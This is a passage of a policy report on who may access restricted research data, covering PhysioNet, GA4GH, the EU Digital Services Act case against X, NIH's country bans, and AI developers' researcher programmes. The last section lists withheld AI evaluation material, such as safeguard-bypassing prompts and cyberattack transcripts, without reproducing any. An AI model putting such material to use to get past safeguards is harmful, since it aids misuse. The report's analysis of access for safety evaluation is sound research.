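GA4GH's proposal would go further than PhysioNet's system, because one registration could give access to many databases. Dyke and colleagues defined two eligible roles, researcher and clinical care professional. The standard terms include promises to respect the limits of participants' consent, keep the data secure and not try to identify anyone.

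Researchers who do not register through an institution would need a registered colleague to vouch for them. Other registered users could see who had vouched for whom, and anyone who vouched for a person could be liable for that person's conduct. This should discourage careless vouching, but it also gives researchers a good reason to refuse outsiders they barely know. The expected use was an adviser vouching for a student. Every applicant would also have to give a position, an affiliation and an institutional email address, so someone with none of these could not register just by finding a colleague to vouch for them.

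GA4GH worked out the details with three genetics projects:

- The Beacon Project lets researchers search for genetic variants across datasets around the world.
- Matchmaker Exchange connects investigators who have patients with similar rare diseases.
- The BRCA Challenge pools evidence on two genes linked to cancer.

ELIXIR, Europe's infrastructure for life science data, then piloted the simplest route, in which researchers log in through their own institution. Dyke and colleagues considered this the safest place to start because it raised the fewest questions about liability. The work showed that registries need a reliable way to remove users who change roles or leave the profession. The pilot did not test how to handle people with no institution.

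In 2018 GA4GH planned to consider extending registered access to patients, citizen scientists, volunteer health workers and journalists in the near future. The standard it later adopted has no category for them. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (Voisin, Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes a digital "passport" that carries a user's permissions from one database to another. Its researcher status covers researchers and clinicians, and their home organisation typically confirms this status. There seems to be no public evidence that GA4GH has since admitted people outside those roles.

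Individual projects have been more open, including the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation and MyHeart Counts, a heart health study that collected data through a phone app. MyHeart Counts checks people rather than institutions. According to *Physical activity, sleep and cardiovascular health data for 50,000 individuals*, users of its data must pass a short quiz, have their profile validated and post a public statement of how they intend to use the data. The public statement is a simple safeguard, because anyone can notice and complain if a paper departs from it.

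PhysioNet probably has a better chance than registered access of satisfying NIH's draft policy, because its staff review each applicant in advance.

### The spinal cord injury commons

The Open Data Commons for Spinal Cord Injury (ODC-SCI), where laboratories share data, has a written procedure for people with no recognised institution. Its oversight committee generally approves applicants from scientific, government or academic institutions it recognises, provided they register with a valid institutional email address. The *ODC SCI Policy for Non-Institutional Users* requires everyone else to explain their interest in the commons, describe their company or other affiliation if they have one, and get a referral from a member of ODC-SCI's leadership team or executive board.

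The extra checks continue after approval. When a non-institutional member asks to join a laboratory's group or see an unpublished dataset, the scientist in charge automatically receives their name, email address and application details. Any other member can ask for the same information. Each year the commons asks these members to update their details and list any published papers. It can remove them for breaking the data use agreement, sending large numbers of requests, or downloading datasets unrelated to the interest they described.

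ODC-SCI's process is a useful model because an unaffiliated person knows exactly what to provide. The rule on irrelevant downloads also lets the commons act before a paper appears, as long as somebody reads the download records. But the referral requirement is demanding. PhysioNet accepts a colleague as a reference, while ODC-SCI requires support from a small group of people a newcomer may never have met. Those people may also be reluctant to recommend someone who wants to challenge their findings. An AI company that adopted the same rule could keep out its critics without formally rejecting them. A panel independent of the data holder would be a fairer source of referrals.

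It is unclear how many people have joined this way.

### What a personal agreement can enforce

PhysioNet shows that a data holder can run a large service without any institution accepting liability. A professor who downloads MIMIC signs for themselves, just as a freelancer would. However, most users probably have an employer or university that could discipline them for a breach, so PhysioNet's experience is weaker evidence about unaffiliated researchers than it first appears.

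The main risk comes from letting people download the data. Users have to take "reasonable and prudent care" over security, but the licence does not require a recognised security standard, let alone the 110 controls that NIH uses. PhysioNet can end the agreement at any time, and the user's promises continue afterwards, but the licence does not require users to delete their copies. The licence also sets no penalty. MIT could sue, but it might recover little from a person with few assets. Losing access would be a serious punishment for someone whose career depends on MIMIC, but not for someone who already has the files they want.

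The licence also offers less control over what people study. It allows any lawful scientific research, so a user could switch to a new topic, as Pesta did, without breaking it. Uploading data to an outside server would probably still be a breach. The freedom to change topics saves researchers a lot of paperwork and suits exploratory work, but it leaves patients with little protection from research they would find offensive.

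Some projects use PhysioNet to share their less sensitive data and add an institutional check for the rest. According to PhysioNet, the Bridge2AI-Voice project publishes measurements extracted from voice recordings there, but requires institutional sign-off for the recordings. This seems sensible, since a recording could let someone recognise the speaker. Independent researchers can therefore study the measurements, but not questions that require listening to the recordings.

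Developers of AI tests have begun to borrow PhysioNet's checks. One dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, requires proof of the same training course, which is a weak safeguard on its own. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) goes further with PhysAssistBench, which tests how well AI models help doctors work with patients and their records. The code and results are public, but the test sessions are shared only with people who have a current agreement for MIMIC-IV, the dataset they are based on. An independent AI researcher with PhysioNet's approval could therefore examine the whole test.

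That arrangement protects patients' privacy. Records that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon would need stricter handling. The owner of such records could still use PhysioNet's method to decide who gets access, but keep the records in an enclave instead of letting people download them.

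## The EU's vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

PhysioNet and the public archives exist partly to help people use their data, but a social media company may not want outsiders to see its data, because their findings could embarrass it or lead to a fine. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, therefore requires the largest platforms and search engines to give researchers access to data. For data the public cannot see, a national regulator decides who qualifies, and the researcher must belong to a research organisation. For public data, the company screens applicants itself but cannot require an affiliation.

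### Two routes to the data

Article 40 of the DSA covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists Meta, Google, X, TikTok and Booking.com among the companies that run them. Researchers must use the data to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as illegal content and harm to elections, public health or children.

| | Non-public data: Article 40(4) | Publicly accessible data: Article 40(12) |
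|---|---|---|
| Examples | What individual users saw; content moderation records | Posts that anyone can view |
| Affiliation | Research organisation | None required |
| Who screens applicants | National regulator | The company |
| Promise to publish results free of charge | Required | Not required |
| In effect since | October 2025 | 2023 |

Under both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what the project needs.

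The DSA uses the definition of a research organisation from the EU's 2019 copyright directive. It covers universities, research institutes and any other body whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes research. The body must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public interest mission that an EU country recognises. A company that controls the body may not get preferential access to its results.

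Under the DSA's preamble, research organisations may include civil society groups that do scientific research mainly to support a public interest mission. This could cover a campaigning charity with a small research team, which a strict reading of the definition would exclude. Such a group has to show that it does real research, but it does not need to be a university or reach a minimum size. A nonprofit that studies AI safety could probably qualify, while a commercial testing company that pays dividends probably could not.

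### From application to data

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for non-public data, which has applied since 29 October 2025. It works like this:

1. The lead researcher applies through an online portal, describing the project, its funding, the data and the security measures. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers can also request data that a catalogue leaves out.
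2. A regulator called the Digital Services Coordinator assesses the application. Each EU country has one. Researchers can apply to the coordinator in the country where the company is established or, if their organisation is in the EU, to the one in their organisation's country, which makes an initial assessment and passes it on.
3. The coordinator in the company's country makes the final decision, normally within 80 working days. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request", which sets a deadline and specifies how the company must provide the data. It can require an enclave.
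4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would create a serious security weakness or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.
5. If the company still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The coordinator can refuse to take part. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands, although either side can go to court.

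The company's commercial interests do not automatically justify refusing access, but they may justify a more secure form of it. The company also cannot add rules on storing or deleting the data, or ban standard analytical tools, if the coordinator's request does not mention those restrictions. This prevents it from granting access and then making the research impractical.

A researcher could still wait nearly eight months if every stage took the maximum time, not counting extensions or court cases. Mediation alone can take up to 20 working days to start and another 40 to finish. A company could delay a study of an election without missing any deadline.

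### How researchers prove their affiliation

The coordinator in the company's country also has the final say on whether a researcher is affiliated with a research organisation. For X and many other large American platforms, that coordinator is the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The company cannot reject someone because it doubts their credentials.

Everyone named in the application has to prove their affiliation, through either an employment contract or "any other form of legal association with the research organisation". A visiting fellowship might therefore be enough, and the rules don't require a permanent or senior post. An independent researcher would be much more likely to find a suitable host organisation under these rules than under dbGaP.

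The delegated regulation also requires less of the organisation. It does not require a signing official to accept liability. A letter from the organisation is one way to show that the researcher has secure facilities, and any confidentiality agreement would be between the lead researcher and the company. A coordinator could ask for more, and data protection law may make the organisation responsible for personal data anyway. But the affiliation rule seems to be mainly a test of whether the research is in the public interest, which a regulator could also judge from the project and its funding.

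### A slow start

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most sought data from social media platforms. The Commission held the roundtable to help launch the first requests to companies, which suggests that none had been sent yet. Anyone who applied on the first day should normally have had a decision by the end of February.

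There seem to be no published figures for approvals or refusals, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly coordinators interpret the affiliation rule. Demand for the data may be higher than the small number of applications suggests. In spring 2025, 116 researchers answered a survey about their needs and the barriers they faced, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*. Some researchers may be waiting to see whether the first applicants succeed.

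### How X screened its own researchers

On the route for public data, the company decides on access, which can leave researchers without it. Twitter used to give thousands of academics free access to as many as 10 million posts a month, but ended this in spring 2023. Article 40(12) began to apply to the platform, by then renamed X, that August, and the company did not open an application form for researchers until November.

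By 8 May 2024, X had approved 12 researchers and rejected 243 applications, an approval rate of 4.7%, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which sets out its findings against X. Three employees reviewed the applications alongside other work. X told about half the rejected applicants that their research did not appear to be "solely" about systemic risks in the EU. The Commission considered this reading too narrow, because "solely" limits what researchers may use the data for and does not require a project to study only the EU.

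X also instructed its staff internally to reject people who were not affiliated with a not-for-profit body. It had treated the article's mention of researchers at such bodies as a requirement. X replied that it had never applied the instruction. The Commission said it did not have to wait for X to use a flawed policy, and concluded that companies may not refuse otherwise qualified researchers solely because they lack an affiliation. It also found that X had wrongly rejected two applicants for being outside the EU.

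This protects unaffiliated researchers unusually well, since most of the other schemes either require an institution or have no stated rule for applicants without one. These researchers still have to show that they can keep the data secure and have no commercial interests, and both are easier to prove with an institution's help.

X's form also asked about applicants' indirect funding and their organisations' board members and shareholders. X could learn a lot about its critics from the answers, even if it never gave them any data. It had already sued some of its critics, and two researchers told the Commission they feared it was using the answers to map who funds the field. The Commission criticised these questions but did not treat them as a breach.

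X's delays, vague explanations and mistaken criteria show that its application process worked badly. X also told rejected applicants that it would not read replies to its email. The number of wrongly rejected applicants is unknown, because the Commission listed 12 rejected projects that seemed to qualify and analysed four in depth. The approval rate alone does not prove that X acted unfairly, since some applications may have been poor.

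The Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failures on researcher access, according to *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026).

### What changed in 2026

Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, wrote that it was still unclear how researchers should challenge a company's refusal. Five days later, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a civil society group, access to an unlimited quantity of public data until 30 June for research ahead of Hungary's elections (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026, *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*). Few people working alone could afford to sue X, so legal action is more useful to organisations with lawyers.

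In July the Commission accepted X's plan to comply. X promised free access, faster screening and an independent audit, and has six months to make the changes. The board of national coordinators had considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission approved it after clarifying what X had to do.

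X also agreed to stop using its terms of service to ban eligible researchers from scraping (using software to collect data directly from web pages). This could matter a great deal to unaffiliated researchers because, as Marsh and Seiling explain, the Commission's interpretation is that researchers who meet the criteria can scrape public data without asking the company first. If X blocks them, they can then prove that they qualify. However, Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X did not promise to avoid technical measures that stop scraping.

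X has challenged the fine in the EU's General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case. If X wins on researcher access, unaffiliated researchers could lose the clearest official statement of their rights.

### Journalists and independent researchers

The affiliation rule for non-public data excludes most journalists, because a newspaper's primary goal is not scientific research. It also excludes independent researchers who have no host organisation. Both groups can try to use the route for public data, but a reporter at a profit-making newspaper might struggle to show independence from commercial interests, and the X decision did not settle that question.

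Public data are also inadequate for some kinds of research. Bekavac and Palmieri used test accounts to record what Instagram and TikTok showed users around elections in the United States and Germany, then looked for the same posts through the companies' research tools. Instagram's tool left out 49% of the posts because the accounts that published them had too few followers. TikTok's provided only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that the platform sends to a web browser. The missing details included signs that a platform had labelled a post or shown it to fewer people. Researchers limited to these tools can learn more about users' behaviour than about the companies'.

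There is a reasonable case for the narrow definition. Non-public data may include the social connections and detailed viewing history of people who did not agree to take part in research. A rule based on organisations is also easier to apply consistently. Without it, a government regulator would have to decide which bloggers and activists count as serious researchers, and might favour those whose politics it liked. Political consultants and rival companies might also try to pass as independent researchers.

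These arguments are strongest when the researcher receives a copy of the data. The risk is much smaller if the coordinator requires the researcher to work in an enclave. The coordinator also already checks each project's funding, purpose and security. Britain's accredited researcher scheme shows that a public body can assess individuals using fairly simple criteria. The EU could create a similar route for people without an organisation and limit their access to enclaves.

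The coordinator publishes a summary of every request, including the topic and the company concerned. This helps other researchers, but even if journalists qualified, it would warn the company about their investigation long before publication. Many journalists would probably find scraping more useful than vetted status.

Regulators still have discretion when access depends on a researcher's organisation. *Data Access for Researchers*, by CELE, an Argentine centre for the study of free expression, criticises how much freedom coordinators have in deciding whom to vet. This discretion affects civil society groups most, since a small advocacy group may not meet the definition as plainly as a university does. If coordinators published their decisions with reasons, such groups could better judge whether an application was worth the effort.

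### Britain's options

Britain began considering a similar system in 2025. The Data (Use and Access) Act, passed that June, lets ministers make regulations requiring online services to give information to researchers who study online safety. Under the Act, research is independent if it is not done on behalf of a regulated service. That test does not depend on the researcher's employer, although ministers could add an affiliation requirement in the regulations.

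In July 2025 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, set out three options for giving researchers access to data. The most modest was to clarify what existing law allows. A stronger option would require companies to set up standard procedures for accrediting researchers and providing data, and a regulator would enforce the rules. Under the third, an independent intermediary would accredit researchers and manage secure access.

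X's record is a good argument for the intermediary. X had a legal duty to give eligible researchers access, and a regulator that could fine it, yet the fine came more than two years after the duty took effect. Most research projects cannot wait that long for enforcement. An intermediary could make the initial decision itself, and Britain already has a body that accredits researchers. The intermediary could become a bottleneck, as the EU's coordinators may be now, but it would have no commercial reason to turn critics away.

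### ChatGPT comes under the rules

These rules will soon apply to an AI developer, OpenAI. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and OpenAI has until the end of December to comply with the extra obligations, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports from a conference talk that the DSA has no category for large AI services, and that ChatGPT qualified because it now includes search.

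A vetted researcher could then ask for non-public data about ChatGPT. The European Commission gives the results of testing new features before release as an example of data that researchers can request. Some restricted evaluation material might fit that description, if it would help someone study a systemic risk in the EU. But the designation might not cover tests of the underlying model that have little to do with search.

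OpenAI could object that sharing dangerous prompts or transcripts would create a security weakness, and in some cases it would be right. But it would have to make that argument to a regulator, which could order access through an enclave instead. Under AI developers' voluntary programmes for researchers, the company can simply refuse access.

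## Rules that depend on the researcher's country

The European Commission criticised X for rejecting researchers because they were outside the EU, but many holders of restricted data do limit access by country. Even a researcher with a respectable employer can run into three obstacles:

- The employer is in a country the data holder has barred.
- The researcher is abroad when they want to use the data.
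- The employer is eligible, but has not registered with the data holder's systems.

### NIH's ban on six countries

On 2 April 2025 NIH announced that institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela would lose access to its controlled-access repositories two days later. The ban affected 21 databases on subjects such as genetic variation, cancer and brain disease, according to ScienceInsider's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred from NIH* (2025).

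NIH's list of countries matches the one in a Justice Department rule, 28 CFR part 202, which came into force the same week. The rule carries out a February 2024 executive order, according to the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). It restricts deals that would give these countries, or "covered persons" connected to them, large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. Covered persons include organisations that a listed country owns or controls and people who live mainly in one, according to NYU's *DOJ Issues Final Rule Targeting Foreign Access to Americans’ Sensitive Data* (2025). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibited human `omic data and human biospecimen transactions* (2025) bans such deals for bulk genetic data and the samples the data come from, unless another part of the rule allows them.

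NIH went further than the rule required when it cut off researchers. According to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*, the rule was aimed at commercial transfers, and the Justice Department had said that an American researcher could still share data with a colleague in a listed country if no sale or licence was involved. GAO notes that the rule also exempts official US government business and work done under federal grants. The law firm Morrison Foerster makes a similar point about NIH's later limits on sharing biological samples in *NIH Adopts Bulk Sensitive Data Policy Beyond DOJ Rule Requirements* (2025).

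NIH had started closing access a year earlier, in April 2024, when it told its data access committees to reject new requests from the listed countries but still allowed them to approve renewals. NIH officials gave GAO several reasons. A few requests had raised doubts about the applicants' identities. Reviewing more than 2,500 requests a year from these countries took a lot of work, and NIH expected to reject many of them anyway. It also wanted to avoid approving projects that it might soon have to stop.

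The 2025 ban stopped projects that were already running. An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that the agency was "ending any remaining ongoing projects" by researchers and institutions in the six countries. NIH's notice mentions only institutions, so the spokesperson's description is broader and could cover someone who lives in Shanghai and works remotely for a university outside those countries.

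One of the blocked databases was SEER, which collects cancer statistics covering 48% of the US population. Researchers in mainland China had published 1,566 papers using it by August 2020, including 459 in 2019. A researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai said many graduate students relied on SEER for their early work, according to an article reposted in the University of Marburg's *US decouples from China in war on cancer* (2025). These students could lose access to the data partway through a degree without having broken any rule.

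Fierce Biotech asked NIH whether American scientists could pass data to colleagues who had lost access, but NIH did not answer. The Data Use Certification for genomic data bans sharing outside the approved request, which seems to rule this out. NIH would find it very hard to check whether a laboratory in Beijing had destroyed its copies when its project ended.

It is also hard to tell how repositories identify barred users, because NIH's detailed instructions are on a wiki that only its staff can read. NIH's guidebook has required repositories to enforce the ban since September 2025. NIH's December 2025 draft policy would extend the country restrictions to repositories outside its own system, so a charity's enclave for unaffiliated researchers probably could not admit anyone living in Iran.

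### Is location a fair test?

The best argument for a country rule is that a government can pressure people within its borders, however honest they are, so a researcher's good record offers little protection. US intelligence officials and an outside expert told GAO that Chinese law lets the government make private companies hand over data.

In *Justice Department Issues Final Rule*, the Department of Justice warns that a hostile government could use AI to combine datasets, identify people with hidden links to the US government, and target them for espionage or blackmail. US intelligence officials also fear that China could use American data to overtake American drug companies. In comments to NIH, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a national security think tank, argued that China's biotechnology industry is so closely tied to its military that ordinary joint research can end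 up helping the military. The foundation supported the ban and wanted NIH to control access to all genomic data from the research it funds.

Some of these risks are more plausible than others. Three experts told GAO that a hostile country could use genetic data to design pathogens that harm particular ethnic groups. One of them called this futuristic, and NIH said scientists still disagree about whether it is possible. Commercial advantage is a much more realistic concern but a weaker reason to exclude a scientist studying cancer survival.

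There is little public evidence that approved researchers in these countries have misused NIH data. None of the 40 violations that NIH reported to GAO involved them. Before the restrictions, NIH's committees approved their requests at about the same rate as everyone else's, around 78%. These figures are only modestly reassuring, because NIH did little to look for violations and a spy would be unlikely to report one. But the examples in a 2021 intelligence warning included Chinese firms buying American genomics companies and hackers breaking into a health insurer, which rejecting data requests would not have prevented.

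Critics object that the ban excludes people because of where they work, regardless of what they do. Gladys Maestre, a Venezuelan-born neuroscientist in Texas, told ScienceInsider that the ban could be devastating to "the few remaining good scientists in Venezuela". A researcher in Caracas now cannot get access, however careful they are, whereas NIH approved new requests from Bryan Pesta in Ohio while investigating him.

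A dishonest applicant can also lie about their location. The researcher in China who obtained ABCD data in 2024 faked an American affiliation to get it. Two experts told GAO that Chinese businesses sometimes hide their origins by using front companies or changing their names. Unless NIH also has good identity checks, the ban works best against applicants who report their location truthfully.

The security argument seems strong when NIH would be sending a copy of sensitive genetic data, since it could not get the copy back from a foreign government. It is weaker when researchers would only view less sensitive data in an enclave. NIH officials also told GAO that sharing data with foreign researchers leads to discoveries that benefit Americans, and that restricting those researchers also burdens researchers in the United States.

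### Britain's rule about where the researcher sits

ONS forbids anyone to use its Secure Research Service from outside the UK "in all circumstances". This rule depends on where the person is, not on their nationality or employer. A British professor on sabbatical in Paris cannot log in, even with full accreditation and a laptop from her university. ONS monitors the service continuously and can suspend people who break the rule.

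The UK Statistics Authority proposed in 2026 that every enclave accredited under the Digital Economy Act should have to detect and block attempts to connect from abroad, including those that use a virtual private network (VPN) to make a computer appear to be in the UK. Enclaves would have to distinguish these VPNs from approved ones rather than block them all, because ONS requires people working from home to use their organisation's VPN.

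The proposal does not explain why location matters so much. One likely reason is that British police and courts can more easily act against someone in Britain. If so, the rule makes the scheme's criminal penalties more credible.

Enclaves do not always enforce location rules well. Government auditors found that staff of All of Us, NIH's large health study, saw only a warning when they logged in from abroad and could then continue, according to Digital Health Insights. The auditors also found that sensitive data could leave the programme's research platform, despite a ban on downloads. NIH says it has since added alerts and now requires staff with privileged access to give notice before travelling. These findings give data holders a reason to test their enclaves' controls.

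### Registering a foreign university with NIH

NIH does not bar universities in Germany or Kenya, but a university has to be in eRA Commons before its staff can request dbGaP data. NIH's *Starting Point to Applying for dbGaP Data* confirms that foreign organisations can register and that many already have. A researcher at either university would go through roughly the same steps:

1. Find out whether the university is registered and who its signing official is.
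2. If it is not registered, persuade the administration to register it and appoint a signing official.
3. Ask the signing official to create an eRA account for the researcher.
4. Wait a day or two for the new account to reach dbGaP, then prepare the request with the university's head of computing.

In about 2018, Cindy, a researcher at the University of Potsdam in Germany, described her attempt to get access to dbGaP data in a bioinformatics forum post, *Experience with dbGaP controlled access from outside the US*. She wrote that she had read all the manuals she could find and concluded that she probably could not apply. She had no eRA account and did not think she could get the other registrations the instructions mentioned, including a DUNS number, which identified organisations dealing with the US government. The instructions also kept referring to grants, and her project had no American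 funding.

A user in Britain replied that his group accessed a lot of dbGaP data and explained how to register. Cindy then found that her university already had a DUNS number and decided to try, but she did not report whether she succeeded. Another user had received access about two weeks after applying, even over Christmas. Cindy's main problem seems to have been confusing instructions, which NIH could fix fairly easily with a separate guide for foreign universities that have no American grants.

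A Kenyan university might find the process harder. If it receives NIH grants, it has probably already registered. Otherwise, one researcher has to persuade administrators to complete unfamiliar American paperwork for a single project. The university then has to meet NIH's security standard or the international equivalent.

There is little evidence on how often researchers in poorer countries overcome these obstacles. NIH does not seem to publish the number of approved dbGaP users by country. The closest figure is from GAO, which reports that about 7% of the roughly 47,200 requests to NIH's restricted genomic repositories in the 2023 financial year came from the six countries of concern. Almost all of these roughly 3,300 requests came from China. GAO does not separate the other 93% into American and foreign requests, so its figures don't show how many came from Kenya or most other low- and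 middle-income countries.

China's heavy use of SEER suggests that researchers outside rich countries will use American data when they can get it easily. But China has far more researchers and research funding than most other countries that aren't rich, so its experience is a poor guide to theirs.

### Linked secure rooms in Europe

Some European data centres let researchers abroad use restricted data without sending them a copy. The UK Data Service's *International Data Access Network (IDAN)* describes a partnership founded in 2018 to connect secure rooms in different countries. A researcher visits a room in their own country and works on data that remain on a computer in another. The network includes centres in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK, according to *International Data Access Network (IDAN)* from the IAB, a German employment research institute.

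Wiltshire, Voronin and Lichtwardt (2022), in *Tested connections between partners with live data and researcher projects*, describe a trial of a similar link between the UK Data Service and GESIS, a German social science institute. On 1 April 2022 two researchers used it for real projects:

- Silvia Avram, at the University of Essex, studied German wages from a room in Britain. The data centre approved her project, and she signed an agreement with GESIS.
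- Simon Parker, at the German Cancer Research Centre in Heidelberg, studied vaccine hesitancy in Britain from a room in Germany. He already had British accreditation, but his employer also had to countersign his agreement.

Avram and Parker both analysed the data and requested results, with only minor technical problems. However, they had years of experience with restricted data, and IT staff were on hand throughout. Avram also had help with her application that most people would not get, and Parker had trouble getting ONS to confirm his accreditation. The trial showed that the technology works, but not that a newcomer would find the process easy.

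The network still appears to be running. *European Network*, published by CASD, the French member, lists the rooms and explains how to book them. Researchers at the Nuremberg site, for example, can connect to French, Dutch, British and German centres. GESIS's *News from the Secure Data Center in Cologne* reports that University of Oxford researchers regularly visit the British room to use German data.

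These links do not seem to conflict with ONS's ban on foreign access, because the British data that GESIS mentions come from long-running household and cohort studies, not the Secure Research Service. If ONS wanted to relax the ban, a supervised room in a partner country would be a safer place to start than researchers' homes, because ONS would know where the user was, and staff could check their identity and stop them from photographing the screen.

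The network mainly serves academics who live near a room in one of four wealthy countries. It saves them a trip abroad, but a researcher in Nairobi would still have to fly to Europe. Researchers who use the network still need an institutional affiliation when the data holder requires one.

### One office for many countries' cancer data

The International Cancer Genome Consortium tried to reduce paperwork by creating a central office to handle requests for all its restricted data. By 2012 the consortium had 47 project teams in 15 countries or other jurisdictions, and without the office, a researcher might have had to apply separately for each team's data.

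The office opened in July 2010. By June 2012 it had approved 123 users from 19 projects and rejected nobody, though it had asked some applicants to correct their forms, according to *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World* (Joly, Dove and colleagues, 2012). The five most recent new applications had taken an average of seven days.

The office also adapted its requirements to applicants' circumstances. It asked for an ethics approval letter only if the researcher's own country required one, and 18 of the 19 projects did not need one. Applicants promised to follow good security practices instead of submitting a detailed assessment, although the office could audit their security documents. Making that promise would be much easier for a university in a poorer country than meeting NIH's current standard. However, the office relied heavily on applicants' honesty, and Joly and colleagues acknowledged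 that legal action across borders would be difficult.

The office still required a signature from each applicant's institution, so it did not help unaffiliated researchers. The available figures cover only its first two years, when few restricted datasets were available, and are too limited to show whether the lighter checks were safe. It is unclear whether the office still operates.

A shared office could also work for restricted evaluation material, since a researcher comparing models from several AI developers might otherwise have to apply to each company. Each developer sets its own restrictions, so they would first have to agree on which countries to accept researchers from.

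## How AI developers decide which researchers get access

AI developers run several access programmes for outside researchers, but most offer access to a model, not to records of the developer's own safety tests. Researchers with model access can run new tests and publish the results. To check the tests behind a developer's safety report, they would also need the prompts, transcripts and scoring, which developers often withhold.

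### What developers withhold

A safety report might give the share of hacking exercises that a model completed without including the exercises themselves. Other restricted evaluation material could include:

- prompts that reliably get past a model's safeguards
- questions about dangerous biology, with the correct answers
- transcripts of a model planning or carrying out a cyberattack
- the tools and settings that testers used to draw out a model's most dangerous abilities

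Some AI testing records would help criminals if published. Publishing a test can also ruin it, because later models may learn the answers in training. But a developer has a commercial reason to withhold transcripts that show a careless test or embarrassing behaviour. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applies without seeing the records.

Most people who see this material work for government testing institutes or for evaluators that the developer has hired or invited. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that invitations are limited and that evaluators chosen by a company have a conflict of interest. They also considered developers' reports on their own adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) largely impossible to reproduce. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models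 to describe this testing in detail to the authorities, but this requirement does not give researchers access to the transcripts.

Independent researchers also hold restricted material. Longpre and colleagues found that people who discover flaws in a model are often unsure whether to publish them, and may tell only a few close contacts. Those contacts are unlikely to include a newcomer with no institution.

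Organisations that build tests have their own access rules, but it is unclear how the owners of tests on dangerous biology or hacking screen people who ask for them. PhysioNet's checks, which PhysAssistBench relies on, would not be enough for such tests because they are designed to protect patients, not to judge whether someone might use a question to cause harm.

None of the OpenAI or Anthropic programmes described here offers an enclave for evaluation records, and it is unclear whether any developer runs one privately.

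### Free credits and subscriptions

Researchers can test many models without joining a programme. Anthropic lets people use its Claude models through an API, a connection for sending requests from other software, as soon as they create an account. Most research programmes only make this cheaper, so an unaffiliated researcher who does not qualify can usually still use the model at full price.

The main programmes have quite different rules about who can apply.

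| Programme | What it offers | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Up to $1,000 in API credits | People affiliated with a research organisation; nonprofits that do research |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Subscriptions for a researcher and up to two collaborators | Academics in listed scientific fields |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | API credits for AI safety and alignment research | Affiliation rule unclear |
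| Anthropic AI for Science | Up to $50,000 in credits per project | Any researcher, subject to country restrictions |
| Claude team plan for scientists | Free or discounted subscriptions for a year | Lead researchers at academic or nonprofit research institutions |

OpenAI says it especially wants to support researchers with limited financial and institutional resources, but its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* requires an active affiliation unless the applicant is a nonprofit that does research. This excludes the researchers with the fewest institutional resources. OpenAI checks that both the applicant and their institution are legitimate to prevent fraud. For a $1,000 grant, an identity check and some evidence of earlier work could probably prevent it just as well.

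A small nonprofit would have little trouble qualifying for credits from OpenAI, but OpenAI reviews applications only in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants receive their credits about a month later. The credits expire after a year and cover only publicly available models. Researchers who move to another institution cannot transfer their credits and have to apply again.

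Affiliation matters even more for OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which requires approved applicants to sign in with the exact institutional email address they used to apply. Computer science is an eligible field, so AI safety researchers at universities could qualify.

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program is the most relevant to AI safety, but it does not give access to Anthropic's unreleased or experimental models. It is unclear whether applicants need an affiliation. In 2024 Anthropic asked alignment researchers to email the name of their institution, their role, a short research plan and links to their most relevant work. It asked for LinkedIn, GitHub and Google Scholar profiles only if applicants had them, but did not say whether applicants could leave out the institution. An independent researcher with a good publication record might still have succeeded by explaining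 that they had no affiliation.

AI for Science is much more open. In August 2026 Anthropic extended it beyond biology to other scientific fields and said that any researcher could apply. The official rules allow individuals to enter. Applicants who have an employer must confirm that they have its consent, so applying is slightly easier for unaffiliated researchers. Anthropic checks whether each project could speed up harmful uses of biology and selects the winners at its sole discretion. It might not consider an AI safety project the kind of science it wants to fund.

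### An award that a university did not clear

Even researchers who win access may need their institution's permission to use it. In *After the Award* (2026), Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University in New York, studied what access programmes say about this. She found 15 programmes that offered AI models or computing power to academic or nonprofit researchers, and saved their public terms on 19 September 2026. She excluded three whose deadlines had passed and two cloud computing schemes that did not explicitly mention AI. OpenAI and Anthropic ran six of the remaining ten, and universities, a consortium and a public agency ran the others.

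Across all ten programmes, Lavinda found only three hidden requirements that a researcher could not meet without an institution's help, though she had expected many. The programmes were much vaguer about what happens after someone wins an award.

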